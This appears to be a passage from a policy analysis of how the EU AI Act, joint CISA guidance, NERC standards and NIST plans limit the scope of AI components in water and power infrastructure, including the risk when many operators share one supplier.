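Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A pump scheduler fits this description poorly, because its main job is to keep the water supply running.

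In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, efficiency or automation no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The official text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, decides whether it has a safety purpose.

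Applied to water supply, these rules would probably work out as follows.

| AI component | Likely a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that monitors water pressure | Yes | Its purpose is protection, and the recital names this use |
| Pump scheduler with an independent cut-off and a tested fallback | Probably not | Its purpose is to save money, and other equipment contains its failures |
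| The same scheduler without a cut-off or fallback | Possibly | Its failure could leave a hospital without water |
| Screen that displays forecast demand | Probably not | It only informs staff |

The two schedulers could be identical products. The danger depends on the utility's tanks, monitors and staff, which the provider may know little about. If a good fallback keeps a scheduler out of the high-risk class, utilities and suppliers have a useful incentive to build good fallbacks. But a provider could also wrongly assume that every customer has one.

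The European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the infrastructure category as narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the draft requires an infrastructure system to protect physical integrity directly. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the route based on the consequences of failure, so the status of a scheduler without a fallback is uncertain.

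### Whether the Act encourages advisory AI

The definition does not distinguish between AI that advises and AI that acts. If staff follow a tool's advice to close a valve, bad advice can endanger people as much as a bad command. A supplier therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the high-risk class just by having an operator carry out the final step.

The Act exempts some of the systems on its list if they only prepare for a human decision. But Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation does not count as preparatory. Functions that only inform staff are outside the infrastructure category. A supplier that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to display a forecast tank level without recommending which pump to start.

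Having the component give forecasts instead of recommendations would reduce its formal authority but might change little in practice. If operators always start a pump when the forecast falls below a certain level, a wrong forecast empties or overfills the tank just as a wrong recommendation would. Operators would also have to work out each response themselves, which takes time during a disturbance.

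Operators have a clearer incentive to keep AI out of protective equipment. An AI runtime monitor would probably be classed as high-risk, even though the AI scheduler it checks might not be. A simple conventional monitor avoids the duties that apply to high-risk systems and is usually the better engineering choice anyway. But to avoid the same duties, a utility may also decide against an AI alarm that would have detected contamination earlier than its existing equipment.

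### The duties and when they start

Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, and make it record events automatically. They must design it so that people can oversee it and stop it safely. The system must also withstand faults in itself and its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Operators must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A lack of records has made it difficult to give AI more authority at utilities, and these logs would help provide them.

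Enforcement is weaker than this list suggests. Providers of infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. Those that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a provider that fulfils every duty may owe no fine even if its system causes a large blackout, so the Act only partly corrects the incentive to integrate too much.

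The duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them when it took effect six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

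Systems already in service on the starting date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy). A private water company could therefore avoid the duties for years by putting a scheduler into service before the starting date and not changing its design significantly, even if a redesign would make it safer.

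Of the five dimensions of scope, the Act mainly addresses task (through the system's intended purpose) and authority (through human oversight). Its cybersecurity requirements also affect connections. The Act sets no limit on territory, so a safety component for one town has the same duties as one for a whole country. On suppliers, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose model or component the system uses. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

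### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published their joint guidance on 3 December 2025. Following it is voluntary. BP, Cisco, four security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance.

CISA and its partners warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure through "tighter coupling of actions". They give no data or example, but the example utility's pumping plan can illustrate the mechanism. If staff review the plan once an hour, they have a chance to notice a bad forecast before it affects the pumps. They lose that chance if software turns every new forecast into a command within seconds.

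The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce false but plausible information. The advice covers only safety decisions, so a utility could still use a language model to summarise maintenance records.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. K-water's chemical dosing and Swissgrid's autopilot act without a person approving each action, though neither South Korea nor Switzerland took part in the guidance. Where AI changes control logic directly, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors or other points where a person can step in. These safeguards are more realistic than approving every action, because a person can't keep reviewing a new chemical dose every minute for long.

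Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to set performance thresholds for this switch in advance, and to add AI failures to their safety procedures and emergency plans. They also recommend listing every AI component and everything that relies on it. The example utility could see from such a list that a failed demand forecast affects all the schedulers that use it.

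An operator should first consider whether an established technology would meet its needs without AI. Buyers should ask suppliers where their models run and what software they contain, and should keep control over when to disable AI features. A supplier that discovers its AI can give improper advice should tell its customers.

The guidance therefore covers an AI component's task, authority and connections, as well as each operator's own suppliers. It includes little about how much territory a component should cover, and does not suggest how many zones or sites one component should control.

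### NERC's standards and NIST's plans

Rules for the North American power grid were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. The U.S.-Canada task force recommended making them mandatory, and Congress provided for this in 2005. NERC writes the standards, and they become binding in the United States once the federal regulator FERC approves them. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but it is not binding.

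CIP-002, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, gives power plant owners a direct reason to limit the scope of their control systems, whether or not those systems use AI. Suppose a plant has four generating units of 500 megawatts each. A shared control system that could disrupt all four within 15 minutes puts 2,000 megawatts at risk. This is above the standard's threshold of 1,500 megawatts, so the system has to meet stricter security rules. If the owner divides it into two separate systems with two units each, neither can disrupt more than 1,000 megawatts, and both can stay under the lighter rules.

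This rule limits scope by the amount of generation a failure could affect, which is close to what matters for containment. But the 15-minute test leaves out slower failures. An AI forecast that gradually becomes less accurate, or a bad next-day plan, could cause a shortage without affecting any equipment within 15 minutes. Other NERC standards cover connections and require utilities to manage the security risks of their suppliers.

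NIST is working on guidance specifically for AI in infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined the plan in April 2026. The profile would add to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. Its topics include predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses performance gradually instead of stopping at once. One example is an optimisation system that openly reduces its performance in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors.

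These topics mainly concern authority and fallbacks. Sheh and Stanley also want more visibility into AI supply chains, which could reveal shared suppliers. Their plan does not limit territory or the number of operators that may depend on one product.

### When many operators depend on the same supplier

When a rule applies to each operator separately, the risk from a supplier they all share can go unnoticed. Suppose four power plants with different owners each produce 500 megawatts and use the same AI service. A faulty update could disrupt all 2,000 megawatts, but under the plant rule in CIP-002 each owner would count only its own 500. Each owner could also follow the joint guidance, question the supplier carefully and reasonably conclude that its own risk was small.

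The incentive problem is worse across utilities than within one. The most reliable supplier may be the best choice for each owner, but every additional customer makes that supplier's failure more damaging to the grid. No single owner pays for that increase or can prevent it by changing its own contract.

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing failures that spread in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely, and a model's number of business users can help determine whether the rules apply. But the rules would not cover a specialised model that schedules pumps for 40 water utilities, because it is not a general-purpose model.

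Pendleton and colleagues focus on this kind of concentration in their paper of 3 December 2026. In 2024 they had examined dependence on a few large cloud companies. They point out that infrastructure and AI now depend on each other, because AI relies on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI service that a utility needs to restore power.

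The paper's proposals are for federal and state governments as well as companies, to be adopted before changing course becomes too expensive. The precedent it cites is that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting security problems ever since. Its main concerns about scope are shared suppliers and connections. Kolasky, one of the paper's authors, proposes a more specific measure in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*: stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, to ensure that one component's failure does not cause outages across the whole system.

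ARI (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the US government designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the reasoning is that a single attack on the companies and equipment behind AI could affect several industries. CISA would lead the sector's cybersecurity work, and the sector would gain access to federal resources. The designation could make a shared supplier less likely to fail, but it would not by itself reduce the number of utilities that fail if that supplier does.

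Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has allowed supervisors to identify technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on and to oversee them directly. A similar rule for infrastructure could require each operator to report its AI suppliers, the models they use and the cloud services they run on. A regulator could then add up how much of the water or electricity supply depends on each supplier, model or cloud service, and test what happens when it fails.

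Such a register would show an attacker which supplier to target, so the regulator would have to keep it secure. The regulator would also have to update it often, because a supplier can change its model or cloud company without its customers noticing.
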